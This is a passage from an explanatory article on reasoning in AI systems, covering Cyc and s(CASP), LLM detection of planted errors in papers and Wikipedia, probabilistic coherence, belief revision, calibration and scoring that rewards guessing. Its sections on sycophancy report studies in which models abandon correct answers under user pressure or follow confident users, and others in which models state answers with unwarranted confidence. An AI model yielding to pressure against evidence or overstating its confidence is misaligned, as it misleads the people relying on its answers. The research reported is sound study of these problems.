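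Deciding what carries over from one context to another is difficult. If P holds in one context and "P implies Q" holds in another, Cyc needs rules for deciding in which contexts it can conclude Q. The real-world rule that people need air presumably applies in *Star Wars*, while the rule that nobody can move objects by thought does not. Separate contexts can also hide a mistake. If two hospitals record different maximum doses of a drug, the hospitals may treat different kinds of patients, or one figure may be dangerously wrong. Putting the figures in separate contexts removes the conflict in either case.

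Some contradictions will remain in a knowledge base as large as Cyc's. Cyc limits the damage by treating its derivations as arguments rather than proofs. When it finds arguments on both sides of a question, it compares them (how to choose between them is a separate problem).

In s(CASP), a programmer can forbid a combination outright with a global constraint. Tudor and colleagues write their rule about sitting and standing like this:

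`false :- person(X), sit(X), stand(X).`

s(CASP) then rejects any solution in which some person X does both. Such constraints are also useful for planning. If someone asks a seated person to turn on a light at the other end of the room, the program can work out that the person must stand up first. If the facts themselves break a constraint, no solution is acceptable and the program returns none. This is unhelpful, but much safer than being able to prove everything.

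Constraints also apply to conclusions that the program derives. A constraint that forbids giving ibuprofen to a person with kidney disease would catch Mr Hill's case, even though the program has to combine two statements to conclude that he takes ibuprofen. But somebody has to think of the constraint beforehand.

Tudor and colleagues also describe a chatbot that uses s(CASP) to compare new information with what it already has. If the two conflict, it either discards the new information or asks the user to clarify. Asking seems better where errors have serious consequences, since the new information may be correct.

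### Finding errors within a paper

Tudor and colleagues give LLMs a failing grade for inconsistency detection because the models have no explicit representation of what is inconsistent. Detection therefore can't be guaranteed, but a model may still detect that two passages conflict. How well it does this depends on whether the conflict is within one text, across a collection of documents or among the model's own answers.

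Scientific papers are a demanding test of finding contradictions within a single text. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had an LLM insert 357 errors into copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. Some were plain contradictions, such as an abstract that disagrees with the body of the paper or percentages that add up to more than 100. Others were wrong signs in equations, false claims about cited papers or typos. Each altered copy had at most four errors, and the researchers also submitted an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms.

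They tested twelve reviewing systems, including one of their own, Skepthical, which runs calculations and looks up cited papers. The table gives the percentage of errors that some of the systems found in the astrophysics papers. Systems marked "detailed" received Skepthical's long instructions, and those marked "brief" received one sentence asking for a referee report.

| System | General | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | All errors |
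|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 82.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 72.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 18.2 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 55.6 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 26.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 58.1 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 35.6 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 11.1 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, brief | 26.7 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 11.9 |

Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, did best on numbers because it wrote its own checks in Python. Skepthical did best on citations because it reads the cited papers, and a false claim about another paper may not contradict anything in the text under review. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that could be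 due to chance.

LLMs also did most of the judging. Three models from different companies decided whether each review had identified each error, and they were unanimous 93.5% of the time. Such agreement can be misleading when models share errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth only about two independent votes. Zubeldia and colleagues chose models from different companies to reduce this problem, but they compared the results with a human's judgment on only one paper.

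Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best system, found 71, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so different systems missed different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. A consistency check can't detect a missing statement, because a contradiction requires two conflicting statements.

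GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in finding those 71 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, so some may be false alarms and others may be real faults in the original papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked the reports of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes the tool reported in 60 papers, so about one report in six was a false alarm. In a separate test, the tool found 54 of 90 planted mistakes.

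Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses 29 real errors from 26 papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single attempt. This is much better than its results in astrophysics, but the instructions were different and errors that lead to retractions are probably more serious than a misplaced digit. The model may also have read about some of the corrections during training. Google reports no false-alarm rate for this test, so it is unclear how many wrong reports an author would have to read to find the real errors.

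### Finding conflicts across a collection

A program that checks a collection of documents for contradictions first has to find the passages that might conflict. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CLAIRE that takes a fact from an article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages, and uses an LLM to score how likely they are to contradict the fact. It can use what it finds to search again.

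For example, one article gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault, but a table in another article gives 1492, the year he was born. An ordinary fact-checking program might stop at whichever date it found first and report it as confirmed.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. The other 21, almost half, were false alarms. So at least 3.3% of the sampled facts conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and CLAIRE may have missed others. Allowing for the size of the sample, the researchers put the rate for Wikipedia as a whole at between 1.6% and 5.0%.

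A harder set of suspicious-looking facts, labeled by people, was used to measure how many conflicts CLAIRE misses. The test half contains 196 contradicted facts and 282 for which the annotators found no conflict. CLAIRE's reported accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed conflicts with false alarms) imply that it caught about 168 of the 196, or 86%, and wrongly flagged about 119 of the 282, or 42%. Some of those 119 may be real conflicts, because the annotators could not check all of Wikipedia. CLAIRE used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so newer models might do considerably better.

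The false alarms often came from mixing up contexts. The system confused people with the same name, compared facts from different periods, and treated rounded figures as conflicting with exact ones. It could also take "Alice believes Earth is flat" to contradict "Bob believes Earth is round". Cyc's contexts handle periods and beliefs explicitly, but editors have to assign each statement to the right context, and nobody has done that for Wikipedia.

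Semnani and colleagues therefore designed CLAIRE to help editors, not replace them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each looked for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and in another with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study is small, but the division of labour makes sense because people are fairly good at judging a possible contradiction but slow at finding the page that contains it.

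### Whether a model's own answers fit together

A model's own answers may conflict without any of them being an obvious mistake. Probabilities are useful for testing this because they have to satisfy exact rules. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the recent daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, with each question in a separate session. They chose this example because it was particularly inconsistent:

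| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The price falls, by at most one standard deviation (a typical daily movement) | 0.4000 |
| The price holds steady or rises, by less than one standard deviation | 0.3833 |
| Either of these happens | 0.8167 |

The first two events cannot both happen, so the probability of one or the other should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833, not 0.8167. Suppose somebody could bet at these odds using tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. They could buy a ticket for each event, at 40 cents and 38.33 cents, and sell a ticket that pays if either happens for 81.67 cents, which leaves them with 3.34 cents. If either event happens, they collect $1 on one ticket and pay out $1 on the ticket they sold. If neither happens, no ticket pays. They keep the 3.34 cents in both cases.

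Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that all of them could be right at once, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Here the profit is 3.34 cents on three one-dollar tickets, or 1.11 cents per dollar. The same figure, written as 0.0111, is the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, with the two separate ones each raised by that amount and the combined one lowered by it.

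The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. False alarms are hardly an issue because the test uses no LLM judge and rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the answers less coherent. Asking all 14 questions about a stock at once almost eliminated the incoherence, which suggests that the model can make its answers consistent when it receives the questions together. But related questions normally come days apart or from different people.

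People are not coherent either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes research in which people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite added up to about one, as they should, but their probabilities for three or more hypotheses that covered all the possibilities added up to more than one.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on a less direct rule. One question concerns whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. The model estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also estimates how likely one newspaper is to be careful, and how likely closure is in each case. If z stands for the possible kinds of newspaper, the answers should satisfy

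P(closure) = Σ P(z) × P(closure | z),

which means that the direct estimate should equal the average of the separate estimates, weighted by how likely each kind of newspaper is.

The two sides differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. The comparison covers only 90 cases, but it suggests that the best models are now fairly coherent on such problems.

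Inconsistency is also a useful warning sign. In every model, the direct answers that clearly failed the test had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those that passed. Running the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it could flag doubtful answers in ordinary use. But it doesn't show which estimate to correct, since the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini and the combined answer was usually worse for Haiku.

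Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because consistent answers can all be false. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. A chatbot that gave the same wrong dose every time would also pass. If a Wikipedia editor had resolved the conflict over the Duke of Châtellerault by changing 1515 to 1492, CLAIRE would have detected no inconsistency.

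## Reasoning to conclusions that may have to be withdrawn

If the premises of a valid deduction are true, no further discovery can make its conclusion false. Outside mathematics, though, premises are rarely certain. Almost everything a person or an AI knows is true only by default. For example, shops usually open on Mondays, and a drug with a good record will usually help the next patient.

Uncertainty builds up when an argument uses many such premises. If each of n premises holds with probability p, independently of the others, they all hold with probability pⁿ. For ten premises at p = 0.95, this is about 0.60. For a hundred premises, as in Cyc's hundred-step arguments, it is about 0.37 even at p = 0.99.

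The 37% is the minimum chance that the conclusion is true, because the conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are. When a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, a parent who doesn't care about first steps may be smiling at a joke. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion raises the minimum. If two such arguments each have a 60% chance that all their premises are true, the chance that at least one of them is sound is 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

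The probability that all the premises hold depends heavily on whether they are independent. Ten premises from the same textbook may be true or false together, in which case that probability is close to 0.95. In the worst case, no two ever fail at the same time, so their chances of failure add up and the probability falls to 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. For the hundred premises, the same calculation gives 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so even premises that are each 99% certain guarantee no minimum probability for the conclusion unless we know how they are related.

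### Induction, analogy and abduction

People also use kinds of inference that can lead to false conclusions even when every premise is true. Lenat and Marcus include three of them in their list.

Induction generalises from known cases. For example, if biologists discover a new invertebrate, the "dwim", and the first specimen has eight legs and two wings, they can reasonably expect most dwims to have the same, because species generally determines anatomy. But one specimen would be a poor guide to how long dwims live. Induction also extends facts through time. Someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago, but this becomes less likely the further back one goes.

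Analogy applies what is known about one situation to another. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes an early program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that compares the solar system with Rutherford's model of the atom. It pairs planets with electrons and the sun with the nucleus because they have the same roles in the relation "revolves around". It gives more weight to relations that form a connected system, so the sun's yellow colour counts for little. Because attraction causes the planets to revolve, the analogy correctly suggests that attraction also holds the electrons, but it also wrongly suggests that electrons follow neat orbits. Mitchell objects that people or other software must first divide the situations into objects, properties and relations, which is a large part of the work.

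Abduction infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, a janitor who finds chairs in a room that look the same as those there the night before presumes that they are the same chairs. Abduction uses an if-then rule backwards. Given that P implies Q and that Q is true, it infers that P may be true, although deducing P from those premises would be a mistake.

Tudor and colleagues give a formal condition. Let T be the background theory, Q the observation and A the set of hypotheses that the program may assume. A selection E from A explains Q if

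T ∪ E ⊨ Q, and T ∪ E is consistent.

The first part means that the theory and the hypotheses together imply the observation. The second excludes hypotheses that contradict the theory, because a contradiction implies everything and would therefore "explain" any observation. The set A normally contains only statements that no rule in T can establish, so that the program doesn't explain a conclusion of the theory by simply assuming it.

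The condition identifies possible explanations without ranking them. If somebody had replaced the chairs overnight with an identical set, the room would look the same. The janitor prefers the ordinary explanation because such replacements are rare, and that information has to come from outside the formula.

### From a mutation to a bone disease

Cyc's project with the Cleveland Clinic, for the US National Library of Medicine, applied abduction to the harder problem of finding causal chains behind statistical links between mutations and diseases. Many such links arise by chance. If researchers tested 10,000 irrelevant mutations and accepted any link that chance would produce one time in twenty, they would accept about 500 false links.

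Cyc's chain of reasoning linking one mutation to early osteoporosis also implied a slightly raised level of active vitamin D, which researchers could check for in the patient database.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's search was exponentially faster when the system was given both ends of the causal chain than when it proposed chains without a target. For example, if every statement led to ten others, searching ten steps forward would reach ten billion conclusions, while searching five steps from each end would cover about 200,000.

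The side prediction is the most important part of the method. Cyc has so many rules that it may well find a plausible path for a link that is only a coincidence. The vitamin D level played no part in finding the link, so checking it can show that the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cyc proposes 1,000 chains and 100 are right. If the prediction comes true for 90% of the right chains and 20% of the wrong ones, it comes true for 90 right chains and 180 wrong ones. A confirmed prediction therefore raises the probability that a chain is right from 10% to 33%. A second, independent prediction with the same success rates would raise it to 69% if it also came true.

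Researchers would also need to compare osteoporosis patients who have the mutation with those who don't, because osteoporosis patients might have unusual vitamin D levels whatever caused their disease.

The case illustrates the method well, but without a count of confirmed predictions it is weak evidence of how well the method works. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier collaboration between Cycorp and the clinic, but that project had a different purpose and can't provide the missing evidence.

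### Exceptions and competing arguments

A default rule needs a way to give way to exceptions. Tudor and colleagues show one in s(CASP):

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).`
`ab(X) :- penguin(X).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and "ab" is short for "abnormal". The first rule means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is abnormal, and the second makes penguins abnormal. Given only the fact that Pengu is a bird, the program concludes that Pengu flies. Once somebody adds that Pengu is a penguin, the program no longer draws that conclusion, although nobody has deleted a fact or rule. In ordinary deduction, extra premises can add conclusions but never remove them. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if new information can remove conclusions.

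The example also shows a limit of the arithmetic about premises. If 95% of birds fly, that figure is a good guide to whether an unknown bird flies, but it is useless once we know the bird is a penguin. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers usually sit a lot at work and gym teachers don't, but a particular gym teacher may sit a lot while recovering from an injury.

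Sometimes several defaults apply at once and point to different answers. Cyc then collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus ask which language Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria in the Basque Country, mainly speaks at home:

- Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, so Fred probably speaks Spanish.
- Most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque at home, so Fred probably speaks Basque.
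- Few people anywhere speak Basque, so Fred probably doesn't.

Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument, the one about Vitoria, and outputs "Basque". But the example's premise is false, since most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Giving priority to specific arguments is sensible, but it doesn't prevent errors when the more specific argument has a false premise.

Preferring the more specific argument also doesn't settle every conflict. If Fred grew up in Seville, an argument from his childhood would compete with the one from his address, and neither is more specific. Lenat and Marcus mention other rules of thumb that people use, such as preferring recent arguments to old ones, experts' arguments to novices' and short arguments to long ones. Preferring short arguments makes sense because they have fewer premises that can fail. For questions such as which college to attend, there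 may be no winning argument, and the useful answer is the set of arguments.

### Deciding which belief to give up

New information can also conflict with beliefs that nobody has marked as having exceptions. Suppose a doctor believes two things:

- Ms Ortiz took all her antibiotic tablets.
- Everyone with her infection who takes all the tablets recovers.

A test then shows that she still has the infection, so the two beliefs cannot both be true. She may have skipped some tablets, or the bacteria may be resistant to the drug. Which belief the doctor withdraws matters, because the doctor might repeat the course if she skipped tablets but would change the drug if the bacteria are resistant.

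The standard theory of belief revision, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and known as AGM, treats a person's beliefs as a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. Its basic requirements for a revision are roughly these:

- The new statement is among the revised beliefs.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
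- If the new statement conflicts with nothing, the person adds it and gives up nothing.
- The person adds no belief that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new statement together.
- Two logically equivalent statements lead to the same revision, however they are worded.

For the doctor, this means giving up at least one of the two beliefs, but the theory leaves open which. The theory is usually meant to preserve as many old beliefs as possible, but its formal requirements are too weak to guarantee this. They permit someone to respond to any conflict by abandoning every old belief and keeping only the new statement and its consequences.

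A sensible revision therefore requires ranking beliefs by their entrenchment, meaning how reluctantly one would give them up. Gärdenfors and Makinson later showed that any method that meets all of AGM's requirements is equivalent to following some such ranking. The theory doesn't specify the ranking, so the doctor would have to base it on how common resistance is locally and how often patients skip tablets.

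AGM also assumes that the new statement should be accepted. That is often reasonable for a laboratory test result, although tests can be wrong. A chatbot that followed the same rule would accept whatever its latest user told it. Later versions of the theory add an earlier step for deciding whether to accept the new information.

Changing a belief doesn't help people who have already acted on it. Lenat and Marcus therefore say that in some critical applications an AI might need to tell people that it is withdrawing an earlier answer. If the antibiotic turns out to fail against a new strain, everyone who received the same advice has a reason to know. The system would need to record which answers relied on which belief, and who received them. Cyc's traces could supply the first record. The developer of an LLM can correct a mistake by retraining the model, but has no list of the past answers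 that depended on it. Keeping a list of recipients also reduces their privacy, which is a particular concern in medicine.

Lenat and Marcus also want an AI to work out in advance what would change its mind and to watch for it. In Ms Ortiz's case, that would be a positive test after a full course of tablets. They admit that people do this unreliably, and they think AIs could do better.

### Evidence and mere objections in conversations with LLMs

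A chatbot's new information often comes from its user, who may offer evidence or simply insist. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user without good reason. Tudor and colleagues treat this behaviour inconsistently. They give LLMs full marks for defeasibility, noting that the models produce new answers when challenged, but fail them on pro and con arguments because the models give in too easily.

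Ma, Zou and colleagues measure good and bad revisions separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). If a model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a note with relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

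| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user stated the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training a model to resist pressure often made it less responsive to evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced its justified corrections by about 50. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but every model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four sets.

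These are small models, and other research suggests that such models mostly pick up whatever answer the conversation contains rather than weighing evidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Tran tested ways to correct 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Repeating the question further corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Retrieved text also helped mainly when it contained the answer. A relevant sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it included the answer, and at most 16% if it didn't. Across four models, sentences that lacked the answer also overturned up to 70% of correct answers.

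Small models have similar trouble when a premise in a logic problem changes. In *DeltaLogic* (2026), some kept their old answer after a small edit had made it wrong, and others switched to uncertain answers or changed answers that should have stayed the same.

Yielding and useful revision are also linked in newer and much larger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the answer of a source described as reliable 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the claims in this comparison were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 also missed many corrections by rarely changing its answer. Instructions to resist the user lowered both rates.

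The models did give some weight to credibility. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that they agree mainly to please the user.

Whether an LLM comes to agree with a user's claim seems to depend more on how hard the claim is to check than on who makes it or how forcefully. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave eight current LLMs 200 questions, with extended reasoning switched off. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. The researchers excluded conversations in which the model had agreed from the start and counted how often it agreed by the end of the others.

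| What the user pushed | Model agreed at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The puzzles came in pairs with the same clues but different questions, so text length can't explain the gap between them. On the harder questions, models gave in during 114 of 321 conversations about puzzles they could not solve, but only 11 of 310 about puzzles they solved reliably. So in most of these failures, a model without a good answer followed a confident user. That may be reasonable when the user knows more, but here the user was always wrong. The 77% for personal choices is harder to judge, since those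 questions have no correct answer.

Emotional appeals and bad arguments were no better than plain repetition at getting models to accept wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer was very effective at preventing this. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted no wrong answers in 548 and 648 conversations, respectively, about puzzles and equations. These figures exclude replies that are missing because Sonnet 5 ran out of space on some of the largest problems. Only two models took this part of the test, and conversations with real users may run much longer than the four turns tested.

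A model can hold firm on familiar facts and still give way easily where its knowledge is shaky, so the 1.3% for facts is compatible with Sonnet 5's 78% in the study by Shapira and colleagues. The questions in that study were harder, and the model had initially got half of them wrong. For the rest, Shapira and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong option.

The form of the objection also changes which models look reliable. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without the user's objection, because models sometimes change an answer simply when asked again. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, while one who only expressed doubt raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and doubt raised it by 21.7. Across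 ten models, a model's rank on one kind of objection was almost unrelated to its rank on the other.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is clearly right or wrong. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any new calculation. A test that counted only changed answers would not distinguish these responses.

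## Knowing when not to answer

Models that gave way to a confident user mostly did so on puzzles they could not solve, where the right response was to admit that they didn't know. Lenat and Marcus cover the ability to do so under meta-knowledge. They want an AI to have an accurate picture of what it knows and can do, and to mark its guesses as guesses. NIST's principle of knowledge limits is much the same.

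An AI can misjudge its limits by answering questions that are beyond it or by declining questions it would have got right. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never say anything false, but it would be useless.

### Calibration

Suppose an AI answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gives 80% for five answers, of which four are right, and 60% for the other five, of which three are right. This AI is calibrated, because at each level of confidence the share of right answers matches the number it stated. (Ten answers are far too few to establish this in practice. An AI whose 80% answers really have an 80% chance of being right gets exactly four out of five only 41% of the time.)

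An AI that stated 70% for all ten answers would also be calibrated, since seven of them are right, but its user would not know which answers to check. The Brier score takes account of both problems. It is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

| Confidence stated for the same ten answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
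|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 60% for five | Yes | 0.20 |
| 70% for all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| 100% for all ten | No | 0.30 |

An AI cannot improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the AI states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The AI's choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses such rules to train LLMs to state their confidence. A model can learn to do this without introspection, for instance by learning that it is often wrong about obscure birthdays.

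*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of current and older models with that of one human tester on 200 questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score that an AI with the same accuracy would get if it stated that accuracy as its confidence every time.

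| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |

The human tester and Claude Opus 4.6 were fairly good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better by stating 58% confidence in every answer. However, results from one person are weak evidence for comparing models with people. The scores also leave out questions that a model declined, which may include some of the hardest. GPT-5 Standard declined 23 of 600 questions, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano declined 112.

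Good calibration on one test doesn't carry over to every task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on 123 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. That confidence implies about two errors, but there were 21. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model declined a question, although the scoring gave them no reason to.

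### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

They trace such answers partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That text often mentions the capital of France, but it may give a private person's birthday only once, in an obituary, and a model can't work out a birthday from patterns in other text. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model at this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

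Such a model can be well calibrated in its internal probabilities and still state falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may reasonably give each of the 365 dates the same probability, but any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. Developers can later train it to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. In a study of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer containing false statements.

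Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

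p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above that confidence. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 version.)

With a penalty of 3, the ten answers from the calibration example score as follows:

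| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points without a penalty | Points with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | −2 |
| Answer only at 80% confidence | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty reverses the ranking of the first two policies. Its size should depend on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They want test instructions to include the penalty because the best level of caution depends on it, and a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given.

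*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It applies a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile from 80% confidence, but the instructions to the products don't mention the penalty. Hiding it suits this test, which is meant to measure how cautious the products are as sold. The test doesn't measure whether they can adjust to a stated penalty.

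### How models respond to a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA with stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but still answered too many. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

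They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This removed many wrong answers and some right ones, so ordinary accuracy fell. When the question stated the penalty, the method improved the scores of all four models. A developer who chose between methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject one that makes the model more reliable. The experiment doesn't show that developers have made this choice, or how much of the problem the scoring explains.

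A model that declines more often may be responding to the wording of the instructions rather than to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these two effects in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but the rate fell slightly, by less than one percentage point.

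No level of confidence could explain some of the models' decisions. A model that declines a question when the threshold is 50% should not answer it when the threshold is 90%, yet individual models were inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions. Moon also supplied the missing estimate by showing each model its own answer and the probability that it was right. The models still barely took the threshold into account, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

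These models are much smaller than the four models in the SimpleQA test, which did respond to the threshold. The result still matters for larger models, because it shows that a high rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model knows its limits. A test also has to check which questions the model declines and whether its decisions change sensibly with the stakes.

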